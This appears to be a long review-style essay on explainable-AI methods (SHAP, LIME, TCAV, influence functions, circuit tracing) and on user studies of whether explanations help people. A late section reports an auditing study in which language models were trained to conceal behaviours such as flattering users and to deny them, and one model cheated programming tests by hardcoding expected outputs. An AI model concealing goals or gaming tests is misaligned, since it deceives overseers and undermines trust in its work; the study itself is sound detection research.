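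*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of four models trained to identify heart attacks in data on 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database. The models had similar accuracy, but SHAP ranked body mass index third in one of them and last in two others. For one person, LIME counted alcohol consumption towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. A score that is true to the model should change when the model does, so these differences needn't be errors, although the paper presents them as a weakness of both methods. They do mean that doctors can't safely read the scores as facts about heart disease.

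### Problems that remain when the scores are exact

Random noise, a poor estimate of how features vary together, and a wrong causal graph are all failures of fidelity. More samples reduce the noise, better data can improve the estimate, and a correct graph would fix the inaccurate causal scores that the wrong one produced. Limits of expressiveness remain after these repairs.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which marginal and conditional scores are the same. The model multiplies independent features that each average 0, and every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If one feature is 10 and the other is 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Their causal scores are also 0.5 if neither feature affects the other. New seeds, more data and a causal graph wouldn't change these scores, and a reader still couldn't tell from them that one value is a hundred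 times the other or that the model multiplies the two. The lending rules "A1 or A2" and "A1 and A2" also have identical scores, even when the scores are computed exactly, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on predicting small changes applies to exact scores too.

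## Explaining with concepts, training examples and internal mechanisms

The explanations discussed so far all describe an output in terms of input features, such as fields on a form, words or pixels. Some questions about a model can't be answered in those terms. Pixel scores can show that a zebra's coat mattered to an image classifier, but not whether the classifier used the stripes or the colour. Scores for the fields of a loan application can't identify the past loans that led a model to treat short credit histories as a risk, or the steps it used to compute its output. Researchers answer such questions with explanations based on concepts, training examples and internal mechanisms.

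Searching for spurious features is a useful test of all three kinds of explanation. A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with that answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. Such a model can score well in tests and then fail at another hospital.

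### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether LIME would expose it. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the classifier got a wolf without snow and a husky in snow wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told wolves and huskies apart. They then saw the same images with LIME's highlighted patches and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

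| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions were favourable. Both errors suggested snow as the cause, which is easy to see and name, and 12 students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. The paper describes no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the pattern by looking at the pictures a second time. LIME only highlighted patches of the pictures, and the students had to recognise them as snow themselves.

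### Testing for a concept by name

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) gives a score to a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method. Users define the concept by supplying examples of it, even if the network's developers never thought of it during training. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a user would start by supplying images of stripes.

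1. Collect images of striped things and a comparison set of other images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of one internal layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by this activity. Its weights form the concept vector v, the direction in which the activity moves as an image becomes more striped.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(a) · v. Here a is the layer's activity for x, and ∇h(a) contains the slopes of the zebra output with respect to that activity.
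5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure many times and discard the concept if its scores don't differ significantly from chance.

Suppose the layer has two units and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the slopes for one photograph are 2 and −1, then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripe-like activity would raise the zebra output. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each S, so it would be the same if every effect were ten times as large.

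The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model that recognises doctors. An auditor could use TCAV to check whether the concept "woman" affected the output. Scores for single pixels can't show this.

TCAV also worked for a known spurious feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital's tag to the training images of children before puberty, then trained a network to estimate age groups from hand X-rays. When they supplied examples of the tag as a concept, TCAV detected that the network relied on it.

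The user has to think of the concept and label examples of it. Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images for each clinical concept, such as the wrist or a particular finger joint, and needed a radiologist to annotate them. Concepts that usually occur together are also hard to separate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes, which are classifiers like the one in step 3, identified concepts consistently until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5, when their performance fell.

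Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, build the concepts into the model. A first stage predicts the concepts from the input, c = g(x), and a second stage predicts the output from the concepts alone, y = f(c). For a knee X-ray, the first stage might predict bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the second would use these to grade the arthritis. A radiologist who sees no spur can correct that prediction, and the second stage then calculates a new grade.

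A concept bottleneck makes the last step easy to inspect, but the developer needs concept labels for the training images and has to build the bottleneck into the model from the start. The model can still rely on spurious features. If most X-rays with bone spurs come from one hospital, the first stage may learn to predict a spur whenever it detects that hospital's tag.

### Tracing an output to training examples

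Influence functions estimate how a model's error on one case would change if its developers removed a single training example and trained it again. Retraining once per example would take far too long, so the method, which Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, uses an approximation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

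where z is the training example, z′ the case to explain and L the model's error. The slopes ∇L(z) describe how the example pulls on the model's internal parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training error curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse converts that pull into a shift of the parameters. The slopes ∇L(z′) then show what the shift does to the error on z′.

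For example, suppose a model with one parameter gives every applicant the same default risk θ. Its error is (y − θ)²/2, where y is 1 for a person who defaults and 0 otherwise. If one of four past borrowers defaulted, training sets θ to 0.25. The slope of the error is then 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for a new borrower who defaults. It is also −0.75 for the past defaulter, and +0.25 for each of the other three. Because H is 1, each past borrower's influence is their slope multiplied by the new borrower's slope, which gives 0.5625 for the past defaulter and −0.1875 for each of the others.

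Dividing an example's influence by the number of examples gives the estimated effect of removing that example. By this estimate, removing the past defaulter would raise the error on the new borrower by about 0.14. Retraining without the past defaulter sets θ to 0 and raises the error by about 0.22. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the formula assumes a tiny change to the data and removing one of four examples is a large change.

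Large networks violate the formula's assumptions more seriously. The formula requires training to reach a true minimum of the error, but developers usually stop training neural networks before that point. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. Even the exact effect of removing one example is unstable, because it varies with random choices made during retraining.

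They therefore tested whether influence functions find training text that is known to matter. They removed all sentences with a certain property from a training corpus, then trained one language model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were the likely source, and a good method should rank them highly. One property was the correct use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". They ranked each training sentence by its influence on this sentence minus its influence on "The boy hurt herself", so the ranking reflected influence on the choice between the two pronouns.

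The models were GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so they are small by current standards. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another earlier study, an ordinary keyword search found text that stated a fact better than an influence method did.

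A user also has to decide which behaviour to trace. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) mixed two kinds of faulty examples into a language model's training data, some with wrong answers and others with reasoning that didn't match the question. The measure of the model's behaviour that worked best for finding one kind was not the best for finding the other, so a user who doesn't know which fault to look for may choose the wrong measure. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could exploit such differences by picking the method that supports the claim they want to make about the data.

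Prototypes are another way to explain with examples. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird by matching its head to one training photograph and its wing to another. Prototypes show which cases the model treats as similar, but not what would happen if those cases were missing from the training data, which influence functions estimate. The network measures similarity by its internal activity, so two image parts can match for a reason that nobody can see.

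### Signals that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether attributions, TCAV and influence functions would help an engineer who doesn't already suspect a fault. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag, stripes or blur to images from other classes changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time. In a sound network, this happened less than 10% of the time.

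The attribution methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient). They produce heat maps, which show the scores as colours on the image. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with an ideal map that marked only the tag. But a sound network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, although it ignored the tag. For the dogs, the plain gradient even scored higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71), so someone who trusted these maps could reject a sound model.

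An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might see only images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps of the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods didn't reveal the unknown signal. The results are less clear than that, because the researchers count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. Still, this difference would be of little use to an engineer who has only the faulty network, and two sound networks can also have different maps.

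When the user named the signal, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but had difficulty detecting the blur. When the user tested only clinical concepts, the faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. With influence functions, more of the top-ranked training images contained the signal if the network was faulty. The user could see this only by starting from an image with the signal and noticing what the top-ranked images had in common.

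Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
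|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. The paper describes every method as ineffective without a warning, but this holds only if an effective method must lead people to reject the faulty model. Even without a warning, each explanation lowered that model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the sound model's rating at 4. Influence functions lowered it too, so they made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

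The wolf experiment fits these results, since the people using LIME saw a visible signal in the images, along with two errors that hinted at it. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME or SHAP, but Bilodeau and colleagues had found that SHAP performed close to chance at identifying features a network was unusually sensitive to.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores for heat maps, concepts and examples can't be compared with one another. They replaced the human user with a classifier that receives an explanation and decides whether it came from a faulty network. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

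| Signal | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |

The classifier was still right 84% to 90% of the time when it used heat maps for images from the linked class that did not contain the signal. Explanations therefore contain information about signals that aren't visible in the image, often in a form that people can't perceive. However, the classifier had learned from 140 networks with known answers, all tested for the same signal. An engineer who has one network and doesn't suspect a particular signal has no such examples to learn from, so these results don't contradict the user study.

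### Following the computation

A circuit is a group of internal components whose connections produce a certain behaviour. Researchers often look for circuits by switching components off. Doing this in Llama 3.1 8B identified the attention heads it needs for mathematics but didn't show what they compute.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for drawing the steps behind a language model's output as an attribution graph. The method has five main stages, and the paper demonstrates it on an 18-layer model.

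1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate some of the model's layers using internal units that are easier to interpret. Only a few of these units are active at a time.
2. Put the transcoder in place of those layers to obtain a replacement model.
3. For one prompt, hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The effect of one active unit on another then becomes a simple multiplication.
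4. Calculate these direct effects and draw them as connections from the words of the prompt, through the units, to the output.
5. Change the activity of a unit and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to units for Texas and from there to Austin. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights another result, that the model used similar circuits when given the same prompt in three languages. Scoring the words in each prompt could not have shown this similarity, because the three prompts use different words.

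The graphs reveal the model's steps only partially, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph doesn't explain why the model connected one word with another. The transcoder also imitates the model imperfectly. According to a summary, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest transcoder's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for drawing these graphs, also calculates the effects of error nodes, so a user can see how much of an output depends on them, but not what happens inside them.

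### Whether these explanations are richer

Like SHAP and LIME, all these methods score influence. TCAV scores each concept, influence functions score each training example, and attribution graphs score each connection. Much of the improvement over SHAP and LIME comes from scoring something more useful than a pixel. For example, a concept vector for sepia could explain the "retro" label mentioned earlier, but image patches can't. SHAP could explain it too if the model took the photograph's tone as an input feature. In a concept bottleneck model, SHAP can score the concepts directly because they are the inputs to the second stage.

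Single scores for training examples lose information in the same way as single scores for features. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because its training data contains two identical records of a defaulter, either of which would have been enough for the rejection. Removing one record doesn't change the decision, so the exact effect of each is zero, but removing both would reverse it. Sindlinger and colleagues list missed group effects among the known problems of scoring examples one at a time.

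An attribution graph can also fail to distinguish "and" from "or". Suppose two words each contribute 2 to an internal unit, which passes on their sum only if that sum exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 3, it takes both words to activate the unit, and if it is 1, either word is enough. The graph is the same in both cases, with two connections of strength 2 leading to a unit with an activity of 4. The user has to remove a word and run the model again to find out which case applies.

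Attribution graphs add a new kind of information because they show intermediate steps. "Dallas" could have the same attribution score for the answer "Austin" in two models even if only one of them used Texas as an intermediate step. Other methods combine two kinds of explanation, such as training examples and feature attribution. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this revealed small image patches that a model used as shortcuts and that conventional attribution methods missed.

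### Searching newer models for hidden faults

Since an engineer can't name a signal she doesn't suspect, recent work tries to discover concepts automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few units from a large collection. People, or another model, then label each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied this method to Grounding DINO, an object detector, and found a unit for hands that appeared to encode a spurious correlation. But a unit's activity doesn't prove that the detector's output depends on it. Proving that would require changing the unit and running the detector again.

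The labels can also be wrong. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) compared units with concepts people had marked in images, then altered those concepts to see whether the matching units responded. Larger collections of units could respond less accurately, so learning more units doesn't necessarily give a user more usable concepts.

Heat maps can also help to find unknown signals if a user examines many of them together. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the maps of a whole dataset, in the hope that each group corresponds to a different strategy of the model. Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly with complex features and with datasets where very few images lacked the spurious signal. They also compared methods for correcting a faulty model, and those based on explanations generally did better than the others. The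 most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterfactual images to the training data. Most of the correction methods they tested needed labels showing which images contained the spurious signal.

Tests of sparse autoencoders on language models often also assume that the fault is already known. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether units can be used to remove a spurious correlation, but chooses those units with the help of a classifier trained to predict the spurious signal. This measures whether the units can remove a known fault, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

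*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the search for unknown faults more directly. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

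With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internal activity. Tools that did use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

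These results concern planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. The investigator was an AI agent, and people might use the tools differently. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test SHAP, LIME or attribution graphs.

One group of models opposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but two tools that only sampled outputs reached 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder revealed units for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

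## Testing whether an explanation helps people

An explanation that expresses more about a model doesn't necessarily help people more. A busy loan officer might ignore a full table of a model's decisions, but notice from a simple chart of scores that someone had mistyped an applicant's income. Only experiments with people can show which explanation works better for a task, and researchers seldom run them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of papers proposing new counterfactual explanation methods included any user evaluation.

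### Five measures of help

Researchers measure at least five things, and an explanation can do well on one of them and badly on another.

- Simulatability is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's output on other inputs.
- Predicting the effect of a change is a harder version of the same test. The person sees an input and its output, and has to say what the model would do if a feature changed.
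- Joint accuracy is how often people make the right decision with the model's help.
- Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.
- Satisfaction is how highly people rate the explanation.

Suppose a bank approves only applicants with both a job and a home, and nearly everyone in the test has both or neither. A participant who has seen the scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0 knows that the job and the home matter, and will predict almost every decision correctly. But if asked whether an approved applicant would still be approved without a job, the participant can only guess, because the scores don't show whether the bank requires both or accepts either.

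Joint accuracy and appropriate reliance can also diverge. A loan officer might, for example, decide 100 cases with help from a model that is right in 80 of them.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Recommendations followed (of 100) | 70 | 100 | 75 |

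Explanation A raises her accuracy by ten points only because she stops checking. If the model fell to 60 correct cases, she would also be right in 60, whereas with no explanation and the same habits as before, she would be right in 65. A study that counted only how often people follow the model would rank A above B.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had online participants each rate whether 12 counterfactual explanations were understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. A participant could rate an explanation highly on all four and still misunderstand what the model does.

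### What a sound test needs

A sound test includes a control group that sees the model's predictions without explanations. Röber and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who saw ranges of feature values completed about 81% of their tasks correctly. Everyone in that study saw the ranges, so we can't tell from this figure whether the ranges helped.

All groups should work with the same model and cases, on a task that people might actually have to do. Some of the model's predictions should be wrong, because otherwise participants could score well by always agreeing with the model. In a test of simulatability, where participants predict the model's output, the researcher also has to hide the explanation for the case in question, since a list of mostly positive scores gives away a positive output.

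An explanation's format can also affect how people rate it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that scores a feature by removing it. The participants, who were members of the public and medical students, reported understanding Occlusion-1 better and trusting it more. But when the analysis accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart. The paper concludes that a preference for text probably drove the trend. A study comparing a SHAP chart with a counterfactual sentence could end up measuring the same preference.

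### Comparisons from 2018 to 2021

In their 2018 paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's behaviour on new inputs after seeing anchors, LIME's linear explanations or no explanation. People who had seen anchors predicted more precisely and with less effort. But participants could decline to answer when they weren't sure. This favours anchors, because an anchor is a rule that states which inputs it covers, so people can skip the rest.

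In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal required participants to answer for every input. They tested five methods, including LIME and anchors, on text and tabular data, and compared people's predictions before and after seeing explanations. They found clear evidence that explanations helped in only two cases: LIME helped people predict the outputs of a model for tabular data, and a prototype method helped them predict how changing an input would affect a model's output.

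The LIME result counts against the critics, because in a controlled test on the kind of data that banks use, people learned something about how a model behaves from a list with one score per feature. Anchors include information about combinations of features that LIME leaves out, but they gave no clear benefit on this kind of data. Hase and Bansal also found that participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

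Xinru Wang and Ming Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021) compared feature-based explanations, similar past cases and counterfactuals on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. The study tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, which participants knew little about, many of the explanations helped with none of these. On the reoffending task, lists of how much each feature contributed, which is the information SHAP provides, helped with more of them than the other types did.

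Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) gave people advice on insulin doses with a rule, with examples or without an explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither rules nor examples led to better decisions than no explanation, and both made people more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong, much like explanation A in the table.

Two studies looked at judgements of fairness. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) found that the style of explanation affected how just decisions seemed to people mainly when the same person saw several styles, and suggested that there may be no single best style. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) worked with a model that predicts reoffending and found that some styles were better suited to exposing problems with the model as a whole, and others to exposing unequal treatment in particular cases. An auditor can't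 treat a high fairness rating as a success in itself, because an explanation that makes an unfair model seem fair does harm.

### House prices with four kinds of help

Röber and colleagues' own experiment meets most of the requirements for a sound test. They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to estimate house prices with the help of a random forest. The data were synthetic but based on the Dutch housing market, and each house had ten features. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups, which saw the prediction with:

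- no explanation
- SHAP scores
- a point counterfactual, which is a single changed house that the model would value at €50,000 less
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature instead of a single value

They also randomly assigned people to see explanations as sentences, tables or charts, so that the results would not depend on a single format. Everyone then completed three sets of tasks.

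1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. Afterwards they learned both answers and saw the explanation.
3. For a final 30, they chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price. Half of these houses had three of their ten features hidden.

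The table compares each type of explanation with no explanation. The first row shows the change in the size of people's errors, measured in standard deviations after transforming the errors to bring them closer to a normal distribution.

| Measure | SHAP scores | Point counterfactual | Interval counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in price, with the prediction visible | −0.10 (p = 0.16) | −0.12 (p = 0.08) | −0.16 (p < 0.05) |
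| Error in price, without help | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| Choosing the model, all features visible | no significant change | no significant change | more often (p < 0.01) |
| Choosing the model, three features hidden | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

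Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these clearly show the superiority of intervals. They report that the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and in the first row of the table the intervals are only 0.04 standard deviations ahead of the point counterfactuals. The table contains 15 comparisons with the control group, so a single result at the 5% level is weak evidence. The result for choosing the model is more convincing.

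They treat the first task as a measure of understanding, but participants could see the model's prediction while they made their estimates. A person who moved her estimate towards the prediction might well have become more accurate without understanding anything. The third row is the real test of simulatability, and no explanation helped on it. People who had seen 20 predictions with explanations were no better at guessing the model's prediction for the next house than people who had seen 20 without.

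It is also uncertain whether the extra reliance was appropriate. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so relying on the model was usually sensible. But the researchers never varied the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people who saw intervals would have noticed a bad model. The participants may not have tried very hard, since they earned £1.50 and a chance of a £50 gift card for about 25 minutes' work.

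The intervals contain more information than a single changed house, so their results fit the critics' view that richer explanations help. They don't support the idea that point counterfactuals are better than SHAP scores.

### Preferences and automatic scores

Which explanation people prefer depends on what they are trying to do. Trapp and Sadeghi (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to compare two ways of explaining the behaviour of a smart home. Participants favoured causal explanations for their simple wording and when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. With so few people these are only indications, but they suggest that a survey of which explanation people like best is incomplete if it doesn't give them a task.

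Many developers use automatic measures instead of testing whether an explanation helps people. For counterfactuals, the usual measure is proximity, which is how close the suggested application is to the real one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that an applicant and the model's designer may judge the effort a change requires quite differently. It tested existing measures against the preferences of 20 crowd workers, then followed 41 people through two days of realistic credit applications. It proposes a two-stage account of how people choose among counterfactuals and argues for measures that adapt to the user. This supports the earlier objection to distance measures based only on the training data.

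### Clinicians and SHAP charts

Hospitals are a demanding place to test SHAP because clinicians are experts in medicine but seldom in machine learning. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked the bars and colours in SHAP charts and the quick overview they gave. Several found the axis labels and units unclear until somebody explained them, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The staff also wanted the charts to show the normal range for each measurement. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* surveyed clinicians about a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS and concluded that they, too, needed an additional spoken explanation to understand SHAP values well enough.

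One of the cardiovascular clinicians approved of a chart because it ranked the blood marker NT-proBNP first, as the clinician would have guessed. Such agreement builds confidence, but it shows only that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. A clinician who trusts charts because they match her expectations will also trust them when the model makes the same mistake she would.

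The Italian project ALFABETO predicts whether COVID-19 patients need to be in hospital. In its study *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, 10 experienced clinicians assessed SHAP, a Bayesian network and AraucanaXAI, a method that explains a prediction with a small decision tree. In a thesis on the same project, Orlowska reports that clinicians found SHAP more helpful than the tree, easier to understand and less effort to read, and attributes this to SHAP's additive form. SHAP's scores may therefore be readable because of the same simplification that loses interactions.

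Those clinicians followed 86% of the model's recommendations, although only half of its predictions were correct. They were choosing between hospital and home, so rejecting a wrong prediction gave the right answer. Even if all of the 14% they rejected had been wrong, they would have been right in only 64% of cases. If they rejected right and wrong predictions equally often, they did no better than chance. Orlowska reads the 86% as a sign of possible over-reliance. The thesis doesn't prove that the explanations caused it, since clinicians might have trusted the predictions just as much without them.

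*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared healthcare professionals' responses to a tool's recommendations with and without explanations. The explanations did not significantly change their satisfaction, their trust or their understanding of how the model reached its recommendation. Their answers on whether the tool would help when they were unsure how to proceed came closest to a significant change (p = 0.056). Depending on the question, 57% to 74% had already responded positively to the recommendation alone, which left limited room for improvement. The paper's correlations and p-values imply a sample of about 23 people, which is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

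Studies without a comparison group tend to describe their results more enthusiastically. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* had 12 cardiologists rate heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP scores. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this strong validation of its approach, but the cardiologists saw no reports without SHAP, and their ratings don't show whether they knew when to trust the reports.

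*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* followed 156 nurses whose hospital used a model to draw up their rotas. Of these, 82 regularly looked at the SHAP explanations, and nurses who looked more often were also more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). The paper notes that satisfied nurses may simply be more willing to look, and that nobody checked whether the nurses interpreted the scores correctly. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions and explanations. The studies here support their view that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is poorly understood.

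### Counterfactuals and beliefs about causes

An explanation can be correct about a model and still mislead people about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two online experiments. Participants had to consider nine factors and advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. A few factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as an office plant, seem irrelevant, and some, such as a penthouse apartment, are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

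The first experiment randomly divided 93 people into three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how well each factor predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

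People who had read the counterfactuals recommended action more strongly than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Their ratings of how well the factors predict salary were not significantly higher than those of people who had seen only the prediction (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed beliefs about causes in particular. The effect appeared for seven of the nine factors taken together, but not for the advanced degree or the employment sector, where people already gave high ratings. The overall effect was small, and the researchers estimate that it accounted for about 3% of the variation.

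They repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a high salary need not cause one. The counterfactuals again made people who didn't get the note more willing to recommend action. People who read counterfactuals with the note gave significantly lower ratings than those who read them without it (p = 0.01), and their ratings no longer differed from those of people who saw only the prediction.

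A bank could easily add such a note. No group in the experiments saw SHAP scores, so the results don't show that counterfactuals mislead people more than scores do. A chart showing that an office plant added £2,000 to a predicted salary might have the same effect. The counterfactuals were also unusually simple, since each changed only one factor. Tešić and Hahn suggest that longer ones might influence causal beliefs less.

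### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about counterfactuals comes from the choice of measure. Röber and colleagues list five studies in which counterfactuals improved people's measured performance and three that could not confirm an objective improvement in understanding. One study is on both lists, so even a single experiment can produce both results. Ratings of usefulness and satisfaction were consistently favourable, so people may like counterfactuals even when counterfactuals don't help them.

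Expertise also matters, but not always in the same direction. In Wang and Yin's study, explanations worked better on the task that participants knew something about, perhaps because they could compare the reasons with their own knowledge. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, less expert staff found the tool more helpful, even when it gave no explanation (the correlation between expertise and rated helpfulness was −0.48). These results are compatible because people who know less about a task have more use for a recommendation but are less able to use the reasons behind it.

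The remaining conflict is harder to resolve. Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped people predict a tabular model's output, while Röber and colleagues found no such benefit from SHAP. LIME and SHAP produce different scores, but the studies also differed in their tasks and participants. Hase and Bansal asked students with some technical training to pick one of two classes, while Röber and colleagues asked paid crowd workers to guess a price, which is harder. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and no study described here varies them one at a time.

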